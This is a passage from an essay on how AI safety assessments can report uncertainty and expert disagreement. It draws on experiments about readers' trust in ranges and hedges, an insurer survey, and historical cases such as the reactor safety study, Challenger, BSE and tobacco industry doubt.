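A busy official who reads that everything depends on the assumptions may put the report aside. Popper and colleagues, who support the method, acknowledge that uncertainty often leads people to do nothing or to make the long-term outlook worse. They recommend policies that officials can start now and adjust later, without waiting for agreement about the future.

The report should also state near the beginning what will happen if nobody intervenes, because that depends on the law. If a developer doesn't need permission to release a model, an official who does nothing allows whatever the developer planned. In the earlier example, that could mean full release and a loss of 1,000. If the law requires approval first, inaction means no release and a possible loss of 100 in missed benefits.

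Conditional advice doesn't have to be long, either. The assessor could begin with "Limit access unless you are confident that the chance of serious harm is below 4% or above 43%." An official can act on that sentence without reading the calculations, though experiments are needed to show how well readers handle such conditions. Mowlam's reaction suggests that at least some ministers can use advice in this form, and that civil servants may be wrong to simplify it for them.

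## How readers respond to stated uncertainty and disagreement

The civil servants who told Stirling that conditional advice would be useless were predicting how its readers would react. Supporters of clear verdicts often similarly predict that stated uncertainty will confuse readers or make them trust the assessor less. In dozens of experiments, mostly with members of the public, psychologists have tested whether stated uncertainty reduces trust. Most of these experiments measured trust or belief, but a reader can trust a report and still make a bad decision with it.

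### Ranges and verbal hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone in the unemployment group read that an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. Some saw only this estimate, others also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and the rest also read that there was some uncertainty around the estimate and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated how much they trusted the figure and the writers of the report, on a scale from 1 to 7.

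Across the three topics, average trust in the figure was 4.52 with no stated uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal hedge. Only the hedge made a significant difference. Average trust in the writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively.

The later online experiments varied the width of the range and the wording, and one asked a nationally representative sample about a more contested subject, migration. The table shows the pooled effects from all four experiments, compared with giving the figure alone. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much individual readers' ratings vary.

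| What readers rated | Range with a central figure | Verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure is | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

If ratings are roughly bell-shaped, an effect of −0.15 moves the average reader from the 50th percentile to about the 44th, and an effect of −0.55 moves that reader to about the 29th.

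The BBC experiment used a live news story from October 2019. Each reader saw one of three versions, which said unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

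These results suggest that admitting uncertainty does not destroy trust, at least when the uncertainty is a range around a measured fact. They are less favourable to the wording AI developers often use. For example, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its CB-2 threshold, a phrase close to the hedge that reduced trust the most.

The hedge probably did more damage because it left readers to guess how large the uncertainty was, and a vague warning can make good evidence look worse than it is. The true range for unemployment was within 5% of the estimate, but someone who reads only "somewhat higher or lower" may imagine a much larger error.

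Van der Bles and colleagues point out that some loss of trust in an uncertain figure is appropriate, because readers should rely on it less. A loss of trust in the source is more serious, since it may carry over to the source's next report. None of the formats for stating uncertainty significantly increased trust compared with giving the figure alone, so an assessor shouldn't expect candour to increase readers' trust immediately.

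### Noticing a range without using it

Readers may have kept their trust partly because they made little use of the range. In the second online experiment, the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was, even though the widest range was four times as wide as the narrowest. The word "estimated" had no detectable effect on perceived uncertainty.

The BBC story reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, but the printed range included 3.8%, so the rise might not have been real. Readers might have missed this, and the researchers did not ask whether they had realised it.

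The same could happen with the wet-lab trial's estimate that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success by 1.4. A reader could trust both the number and its authors but forget how wide the interval was. The report should also explain the range in words, because printing the numbers was not enough to keep many readers from misunderstanding the IPCC sentences.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, concludes from the Cambridge experiments in its *Paper Summary* that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". The experiments tested statements of fact about the present or recent past, so the conclusion is reasonable for a result like the uplift in a completed trial. It may not extend to forecasts, such as the chance that somebody will use a model to start an epidemic, because van der Bles and colleagues warn that people may find uncertainty about the future harder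 to handle. Their participants were also all in the UK.

### When the uncertainty is a disagreement

The broadest survey of this research is by Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*. They found 48 publications, containing 68 experiments with 38,947 participants, and sorted the uncertainty in them into four types:

- **Deficient uncertainty** is a known gap in knowledge, such as a question that needs more research.
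- **Technical uncertainty** is a range, a probability or a margin of error.
- **Consensus uncertainty** is disagreement among experts or between studies.
- **Scientific uncertainty** is the general possibility that later discoveries will change what scientists now believe.

Gustafson and Rice found the worst results for disagreement. Of the roughly 30 publications that tested it, 17 reported a negative effect and none reported a positive one. They found that technical uncertainty had either positive effects or none. Results for gaps in knowledge were mixed, and few researchers had tested the general possibility that findings could change.

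Researchers have suggested several reasons why reporting a disagreement persuades readers less than giving a range. People seem to dislike conflict more than vagueness. Readers may also roughly average the experts' views, so one dissenter shifts the average. Only a disagreement tells readers that some experts or studies contradict the claim, which is direct evidence against it. A range such as 10% to 30% doesn't present an opposing side that readers could take.

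The contrast may be smaller than these counts suggest. Gustafson and Rice counted significant results without pooling effect sizes, and many of the samples were very small. They recorded the Cambridge experiments as showing no harm from ranges, although in the pooled results ranges caused a small but significant drop in trust in the number. Their table also includes early experiments on chemical hazards in which a range increased trust but lowered perceived expertise.

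Gustafson and Rice called an effect "negative" when a message was less persuasive, meaning that readers believed it less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. They left out experiments that measured whether readers had understood the message correctly. In several of the 17 publications, the main finding was that readers thought scientists were less certain, which is the correct conclusion when scientists are divided.

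Readers who conclude that scientists are divided are wrong when a report exaggerates the disagreement. Many of the experiments on how readers respond to disagreement concerned vaccines or climate change, where a few dissenters can hide broad agreement. In one vaccine experiment, a caveat that came with information about the weight of the evidence made readers think that scientists were more certain and less divided. This result supports stating how many reviewers took each side.

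Readers' responses also depend on the subject. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested all four types of uncertainty on more than 2,000 Americans. Only disagreement had significant negative effects, and only for climate change, not for food labelling or dangerous machinery.

### Readers who already have a view

An average effect near zero can result from groups reacting in opposite ways. In one experiment from the 2020 review, a message that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. In another, greater expert agreement on environmental policy increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among those who did not, perhaps because the agreement looked like collusion. A unanimous verdict may therefore fail to persuade the readers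 who most distrust the experts behind it.

Studies disagree on whether readers' existing views change how they respond to stated uncertainty. In the Cambridge experiment on migration, people's attitudes to immigration made no difference. But Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) proposed that uncertainty lowers trust more when the evidence fits what a reader already believes, and they titled their paper *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. If that holds for AI, a wide interval around a reassuring result could lower trust among readers who think AI is safe and raise it among readers who are worried about it.

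Researchers measure readers' reactions to uncertainty inconsistently. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) examined 58 studies and found 68 different measures of uncertainty, which makes it hard to tell whether two experiments really disagree.

### Two vague sources or two that conflict

People generally prefer sources that agree on a vague estimate to sources that conflict, even when the lowest and highest figures are the same. For example, they would rather have two reviewers both put the chance of an accident between 10% and 30% than have one say 10% and the other 30%. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found this preference in three studies and also found that people judged conflicting sources less credible than vague ones that agreed.

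He offers two explanations. Conflict between sources makes people suspect that a source is incompetent or untrustworthy. It also forces them to disagree with at least one source, whereas if both sources are merely vague, they can agree with both and have to tolerate only the uncertainty.

Smithson found that when the possible outcome was bad, people were almost evenly split between preferring vague evidence and preferring conflicting evidence. When a bad outcome was probable, they tended to prefer conflicting evidence, perhaps because one optimistic source gave them some hope. But conflicting sources lost credibility whether the outcome was good or bad. Readers of a safety assessment might therefore not mind being told that experts disagree about a catastrophe, but think less of those experts.

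Conflict aversion may also matter less once a reader has to act. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people treated conflict and vagueness alike when they chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. They strongly disliked conflict only when they chose directly between a conflicting gamble and an equivalent vague one. An official with a single safety report is usually in the first situation, choosing between actions rather than between kinds of uncertainty.

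People writing the report are closer to the second situation. Reviewers who put the chance at 10% and reviewers who put it at 30% have a reason to sign a statement that it is "10% to 30%" if they expect a shared range to make them look more credible. Readers of that statement would not learn that the reviewers disagreed.

### How insurers priced a disagreement

Officials read risk assessments as part of their work, so experiments with students and news readers may be a poor guide to how they behave. The nearest comparison is with insurers. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of 80 people who worked for US insurance companies, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries.

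Each insurer imagined covering 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane damage, with a $100,000 claim for each damaged home. Two risk-modelling firms estimated the annual chance of damage. In one version, both firms put it at 1%. In another, both gave a range from 0.5% to 2%. In the third, one firm confidently estimated 0.5% and the other 2%. The insurers then stated the lowest annual premium they would charge per home, excluding administrative costs. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

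| Hazard | Both firms estimate 1% | Both estimate 0.5–2% | One estimates 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Both kinds of uncertainty raised the premium, by 25% for a shared range and 30% for a conflict. The overall difference was not statistically significant. Compared with a shared range, insurers charged more under conflict for floods and hurricanes, though not significantly, and significantly less for fire.

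The insurers may have penalised uncertainty less than these figures suggest. The midpoint between 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which gives an expected loss of $1,250, compared with $1,000 at 1%. An insurer who simply used the midpoint would therefore raise the premium by 25%. Measured against these expected losses, the average markup was 28% when the firms agreed on 1%, 28% with the shared range and 33% with the conflict.

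Cabantous and colleagues checked for this and still found an aversion to uncertainty, but they used an expected loss of $1,125 instead of $1,250. The median premiums still support their conclusion: $1,000 when the firms agreed on 1%, $1,500 when they gave the same range, and $1,925 when they disagreed. The last figure is close to the $2,000 implied by the more pessimistic firm's estimate. Some insurers probably averaged the two estimates while others leaned towards the worse one.

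Disagreement also affected what the insurers thought of their advisers, but mainly for fire. All of them considered both firms competent when the firms agreed on a 1% chance of fire damage. When the firms disagreed, only 60% did, and 44% suspected that at least one firm had done poor work. For floods, only 17% suspected poor work when the firms disagreed, and all the insurers said the estimate was very difficult.

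A likely reason is that insurers have extensive records of house fires and expect competent experts to agree about them, but don't expect the same for floods and hurricanes. If so, readers may forgive disagreement when they know the question is hard. An AI report could explain why its question is hard, though the survey didn't test whether such an explanation would make readers more forgiving.

### Less trust can lead to a better decision

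The insurers set a price in every version, so the uncertainty did not stop them from acting. But nobody checked their prices against actual losses, and no group received only a verdict, such as "low risk", for comparison. The survey therefore can't show whether the extra information improved their decisions.

An insurer can trust its advisers more and still make a worse decision, as an example with the same figures shows. Suppose the true annual chance of damage is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%. One insurer sees only the 0.5% estimate, trusts it completely and charges $500 a home. Expected claims are $1,250 a home, so the insurer loses $750 a home on average, or $750,000 a year across 1,000 homes. Another insurer sees both estimates and suspects that one of the firms is incompetent, but it charges $1,250 a home and breaks even on average.

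Assessors who leave out a disagreement to protect their credibility may therefore lead readers to worse decisions, and the trust they protect may not last. Most of these experiments measured trust within minutes, before readers could learn whether a confident statement was true. British officials lost a great deal of trust when their assurances about BSE ("mad cow disease") proved wrong.

Insurers also have an easier choice than many officials. They can raise a premium by any amount, whereas a minister may have to either allow a product or ban it. Insurers regularly work with probabilities and have no voters to satisfy. The survey suggests that professionals can act on conflicting estimates, but a minister could respond to the same estimates by postponing the decision.

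### Choosing a format

Assessors can print a range beside a central estimate without losing much trust, but printing the range alone is riskier. In the Cambridge experiment that compared the most formats, a range alone lowered trust in the figure, as did a margin of error written as "±99,000". Printing the same limits as a range beside the central figure did not. Assessors should use the range instead of general hedges such as "there is some uncertainty", which give readers less information and lower trust more.

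How to report a gap in knowledge is harder to advise on because experiments on readers' responses have had mixed results. Naming the missing test is still more sensible than writing that more research is needed. For example, "We have not tested this model with novices in a laboratory" shows readers why the assessment is uncertain and what test could resolve the doubt.

Disagreement needs the most explanation. If a report states only that AISI and OpenAI ranked GPT-6 Astra differently, readers may suspect that one of them is incompetent or dishonest. Explaining how the two sets of tests differed can prevent some of this suspicion, because readers can then attribute the different rankings to the tests. When reviewers disagree about something nobody can yet measure, the report should explain that too, since the flood results suggest that readers are more tolerant when a question is plainly difficult.

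The explanation for a disagreement must be honest. Reviewers sometimes make mistakes, and a developer could describe every objection as the natural result of a hard question. For example, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and readers were right to think less of the survey.

### Readers of AI safety reports

Experiments on how readers respond to stated uncertainty about AI risk are hard to find, and the closest research is about other features of risk messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) considered why warnings of human extinction have not led to sustained public action. Because they focused on how to mobilise people, their work does not show how readers would respond to a range of estimates or a dissenting view in a risk report.

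Findings about official statistics may not transfer to AI companies, because the BBC readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.28 out of 7 on average. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, and that these views did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) traces the difference to a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. Readers with that belief might take a wide interval as a sign of honesty, or as proof that the developer does not understand its own product.

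Unlike national statisticians, developers also have a product to sell, so a reader may reasonably suspect that a company states uncertainty to avoid admitting a danger. The same interval might be more credible from an outside evaluator. An experiment could test this by changing only the name on the report.

A better experiment would give officials different versions of one assessment: a verdict, an estimate with a range, an unexplained disagreement, and a disagreement with the reasons for it. The officials would then choose among full release, limited release and no release. If the researchers invented the case, they would know the true odds and could score the officials' choices as well as measure their trust.

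Recruitment would limit which effects such an experiment could detect. It would need about 50 officials per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the verbal hedge on trust in a figure, and about 700 per version to have the same chance of detecting one as small as that of the range.

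## What past cases show about early verdicts and prolonged doubt

No one has yet run an experiment that gives officials different versions of a safety report and scores their decisions, so the closest evidence comes from past failures. In some, assessors closed a question while the evidence still conflicted, and in others the question was kept open after the evidence had settled. Questions were closed too soon in the early accounts of reactor safety and of "mad cow disease" in Britain, while the tobacco industry kept a question open for decades. The managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger did some of both.

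### The reactor study and its summary

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of the chance of a serious reactor accident. Its earlier estimates were awkward for the agency. A 1957 report had put the possible toll of one accident at 3,400 deaths, and an unpublished update in the 1960s had a worst case of perhaps 45,000, but neither gave a credible probability. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the agency's general manager hoped the new study would supersede the earlier work. One commissioner, James Ramey, saw the study's value for public relations and added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones, which became the executive summary.

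Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the study, known as WASH-1400. His team estimated how often valves, pumps and other parts fail, then combined these estimates using event trees, which trace what could follow from a fault, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 17,000 a year for each reactor, much higher than the one in a million that experts had usually assumed.

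The operating record was too short to confirm either figure. By 1978 large commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true rate were 1 in 100 per reactor-year, the chance of no melt in that time would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The record was therefore good evidence against rates much above 1 in 100, but support for any lower rate, down to 1 in 17,000, had to come from the calculation.

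The executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gave readers little sense of how uncertain its reactor estimates were. One table listed an American's yearly chance of dying in a car accident (1 in 4,000), by lightning (1 in 2 million) and in a reactor accident (1 in 5 billion). The car figure came from a count of 55,791 deaths in a year, while the reactor figure came from a model of a kind of accident that had never happened. The summary did include some caveats. Notes under the charts gave the nuclear probabilities a margin of a factor of five either way, and a footnote explained that the charts counted only deaths soon after an accident. The summary also left society to decide whether the risk was acceptable. But the commission told the press that the study was "soundly based" and that the risk was very low.

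Its predecessor's regulatory staff had reached much the same view. Muntzing's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* reported that they substantially agreed with the conclusion, though they thought some of the calculations of an accident's consequences were optimistic.

After a senior congressman complained about the summary, the commission appointed seven outside reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error ranges were too narrow and called them "greatly understated". They also found that the summary, the part most widely read by the public and policymakers, described the study poorly and did not adequately convey the consequences of an accident.

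One of their objections was that Rasmussen's team had no good way to quantify failures with a common cause, such as a fire that disables a pump and its backup. For example, suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. If 5% of one pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail about once in 20,000 demands, or 50 times as often.

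Science Applications, Inc.'s later report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, defended the numbers but agreed with this criticism of the ranges. It concluded that the average risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but the error bars were 13 times too small. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the study had exaggerated the danger and still agree that it was overconfident.

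In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It ordered staff to send out the study only with the reviewers' critique attached. But it kept the method and let staff use the numbers to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account.

The study had been more useful for identifying what could cause an accident than for estimating how likely one was. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that designers had concentrated on. Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this finding. In March 1979, a stuck valve and mistakes by operators led to a partial core melt at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. At the draft's rate of one core melt per 17,000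 reactor-years, there would be only about a 2% chance of a core melt in 300 reactor-years. One accident cannot disprove that rate, but it makes a higher one more plausible.

### Two estimates for the shuttle

NASA launched Challenger on 28 January 1986, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it.

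In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

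The engineers had more evidence. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They were treating a requirement for the shuttle as an estimate of its reliability.

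Before Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, the shuttle's record could not settle the disagreement. Twenty-four safe flights in a row had a 79% probability under the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight, and were almost certain under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely would, after those 24 flights, have given the managers' estimate only a 56% probability of being right. After the loss, the odds would have been nearly 800 to 1 in favour of the engineers' estimate. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

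NASA managers treated successful flights as proof of safety, much as the Nimrod's owners did. Gas had eroded O-rings on earlier missions, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius, and officials said this left a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, had a model in which gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a sealing ring, and a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed after losing 0.095 inches. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and the backup ring was also damaged. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA's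 top shuttle managers did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Headquarters did receive a briefing in August 1985, but it both described the weak backup seal as "most critical" and concluded that it was safe to continue flying, so managers could rely on the conclusion and leave the warning to the engineers.

### What "inconclusive" meant the night before launch

On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. The flight at that temperature had also produced the worst leak of soot past a seal. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to fill a gap. In a bench test, a ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, but at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

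Some of the evidence did not support the engineers' recommendation against launching Challenger in the cold. Soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so temperature could not be the whole explanation. When NASA asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

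Thiokol's managers then left the call for about half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, they returned and said that they recommended launching because the evidence on temperature was inconclusive.

Contractors usually had to show that a shuttle was ready, so inconclusive evidence about the seals would normally have stopped the Challenger launch. But Lund testified that on the night before the launch, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Managers had reversed the burden of proof, so gaps in the data counted in favour of launching. Nobody could prove that the seals would fail, because seals had been damaged on earlier flights without a disaster.

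The managers also gave too much weight to a conflict between two flights, one cold and one warm. Investigators later reviewed all 24 earlier flights and found heat damage to the O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the case because the investigators chose the dividing line afterwards. NASA had the records of the undamaged flights before the launch. Assessors can resolve some conflicts in evidence by including the cases in which nothing happened.

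Even without that comparison, the doubt was enough to justify waiting. Suppose, using invented figures, that a day's delay costs $2 million and a lost shuttle costs $4 billion, leaving aside the lives of the crew. Waiting a day for warmer weather is then worthwhile if the cold adds more than 1 in 2,000 to the chance of losing the shuttle. Boisjoly could not say how large the added risk was, but nobody at the meeting had grounds to think it was that small.

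The Presidential Commission concluded that the decision to launch Challenger was flawed and that the managers who made it would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. They were told the shuttle was ready, but not that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that its engineers still objected. A Marshall manager testified that he chose not to pass the concern up to the next level. The commission also found that Marshall tended to contain serious problems and try to resolve them internally (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

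### Britain's assurances about beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", destroys the brains of cattle. British government vets identified it in November 1986. Nobody knew whether people could catch it. Sheep had long suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, and there was no sign that it infected people, but that was only indirect evidence about a new disease in cattle.

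In February 1989 a group of experts chaired by Sir Richard Southwood advised the government that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health. They added that if they were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". The group gave a low likelihood on a provisional basis and warned about the stakes, which was close to the graded reporting that climate scientists and intelligence agencies later adopted. Later that year the government banned the tissues most likely to carry the infection, including the brain and spinal cord, from human food.

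Ministers and officials gave the public a much firmer message. In May 1990 news broke that a pet cat had died of a similar brain disease, which suggested that BSE might cross between species. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and the chief medical officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. The European Union banned exports of British beef within days. The new form has killed 178 people in the UK.

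The official inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials had sincerely believed the risk to people was remote. They had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry called the resulting "campaign of reassurance" a mistake. Officials had also cited the Southwood report for years as if it were settled science and left out its warning.

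Besides damaging trust, the reassurance that beef was safe gave slaughterhouse workers less reason to take care over precautions that seemed unnecessary. According to the Phillips Inquiry, the government had not properly explained the possible risk to the people who had to carry out its precautions. In 1995 inspectors found carcasses that had left slaughterhouses with pieces of spinal cord still attached. An assessor who overstates a product's safety can therefore weaken the safeguards that the verdict depends on.

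Officials had reason to fear overreaction. A public warning in 1989 could have ruined farmers over a danger that most experts thought unlikely. The eventual death toll was also far below some projections, one of which allowed for more than 100,000 deaths. But the government could have kept the same precautions while telling people that beef was probably safe, why officials were removing certain tissues, and what evidence would change their minds.

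### How tobacco companies sold doubt

The three cases so far support reporting uncertainty openly. Tobacco is the strongest case against this, because the companies exploited the kind of caveat that a candid report contains.

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a comparison of 649 men with lung cancer and 649 similar hospital patients without it. Only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times higher among the cancer patients. Other studies that year had similar results. From 1954, researchers who had followed large groups of healthy people reported that smokers were much more likely to die of lung cancer.

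The main American tobacco companies responded in January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They claimed that authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer and that there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes. They promised to fund research, and the industry maintained for decades that the question was open.

Some of the uncertainty was real. Nobody had shown how smoke produces a tumour, and researchers could not randomly assign people to smoke for 30 years. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid adviser to tobacco manufacturers, suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and develop cancer. He pointed to studies in which identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins.

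In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how strong such a gene would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless and carriers of the gene have *r* times the cancer risk of other people. If a share *s* of smokers and a share *n* of non-smokers carry it, smokers' risk relative to non-smokers' is:

[1 + *s*(*r* − 1)] / [1 + *n*(*r* − 1)]

When smokers are more likely to carry the gene, this ratio is always less than *s*/*n*, however large *r* is. To explain a ninefold difference in risk, the gene would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, more than 90% of smokers would have to. Nobody had found such a gene. Cornfield and colleagues had turned a vague possibility into a claim that researchers could check, and the claim looked very implausible.

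By 1958, people inside the tobacco industry largely accepted that smoking causes lung cancer. Three scientists from the British industry toured American companies and laboratories that year and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed it. In 1964, the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In 1969, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "Doubt is our product", because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind.

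In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major tobacco companies had violated a racketeering law by conspiring for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. She relied heavily on internal documents that showed the companies knew more than they admitted. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

In the 1960s, a report that gave every objection equal space would have helped the companies, because readers who see a few dissenters may conclude that scientists are divided, as the vaccine experiments showed. Waiting for the last doubts to disappear also does harm. Suppose officials are 90% sure that a product kills 50,000 people a year. Each year without action then means 45,000 deaths on average. If 90% certainty already justifies acting, waiting for a study that would raise it to 99% gains nothing.

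### The part played by the default

The harm done by an early verdict or prolonged doubt depended on what people did while the question was open. After the Southwood report, the British government removed the riskiest tissues from food without knowing whether BSE could infect people. That was the right response, but the government described the result with more confidence than it had. Cigarettes stayed on sale unless someone intervened, so tobacco companies used doubt to prevent action.

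Doubt had the opposite effect when an American company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, including about nerve damage. The company could not sell the drug without approval. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company later withdrew its application. Kelsey had not proved that thalidomide was dangerous, so her objection would have failed under the rule that Thiokol's engineers faced the night before the Challenger launch, when they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

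An assessor can therefore keep a scientific question open and still recommend a firm interim decision, with a review date.

### What the cases can prove

Governments held inquiries into Challenger and BSE because people had died, and into the prewar estimate on Iraq because it was wrong. They rarely investigate early verdicts that turn out to be correct, so these cases can show how early verdicts fail but not how often. Suppose assessors declare 1,000 products safe, and 990 of them are. If inquiries follow all ten failures and ten of the successes, half of the investigated verdicts will be wrong, although the true error rate is 1%.

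False alarms also leave fewer traces. After an outbreak of swine flu at an army base in 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and stopped when some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder. That mistake was public enough to attract a study. When a regulator wrongly rejects a useful medicine, there may be no identifiable victims, so past inquiries probably make caution look better than it is.

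Hindsight adds to the problem because reviewers who know the outcome can pick out one correct warning from many that came to nothing. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's view of Challenger as a failure to prevent a predictable accident. The engineers did predict trouble, but in July 1985 Boisjoly described the seal's chances as "a jump ball", or even odds, if the same damage occurred in a more critical joint.

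Some of the lessons don't depend on the outcome. The reactor study's error ranges were too narrow regardless of the accident at Three Mile Island, and Lewis and colleagues identified the problem six months before it. Thiokol's managers would have been wrong to treat "inconclusive" as a reason to launch even if Challenger had landed safely. The tobacco companies' public statements contradicted their own private documents at the time. These cases are therefore better evidence about reasoning and honesty than about the right degree of caution.

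### Telling honest doubt from manufactured doubt

Assessors need to decide which doubts should delay a decision, usually without access to a doubter's private memos. They can ask what evidence would resolve the doubt and who would be harmed by waiting for it.

| Doubt | What could have ended it | Who paid while it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers: the seals might fail in the cold | Tests of cold seals, or a launch in warmer weather | NASA and Thiokol, if they had waited |
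| Lewis and colleagues: the reactor risk figures were too certain | Better failure data and proper peer review | Nobody directly, since they did not ask for reactors to close |
| British officials: BSE might not infect people | Monitoring for unusual cases of human brain disease | People who ate beef |
| Tobacco companies: smoking might not cause cancer | Nothing the companies were willing to accept | Smokers |

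The British officials partly pass this test, because the government set up a unit in 1990 to look for changes in Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and that unit found the cases that proved the reassurances wrong. Tobacco companies also paid for research, but when evidence arrived, they asked for more. An assessor can guard against this by having doubters state in advance what result they would accept and how soon someone could get it. Otherwise a doubter can ask for proof that is impossible or unethical to get, such as an experiment that makes people smoke for 30 years.

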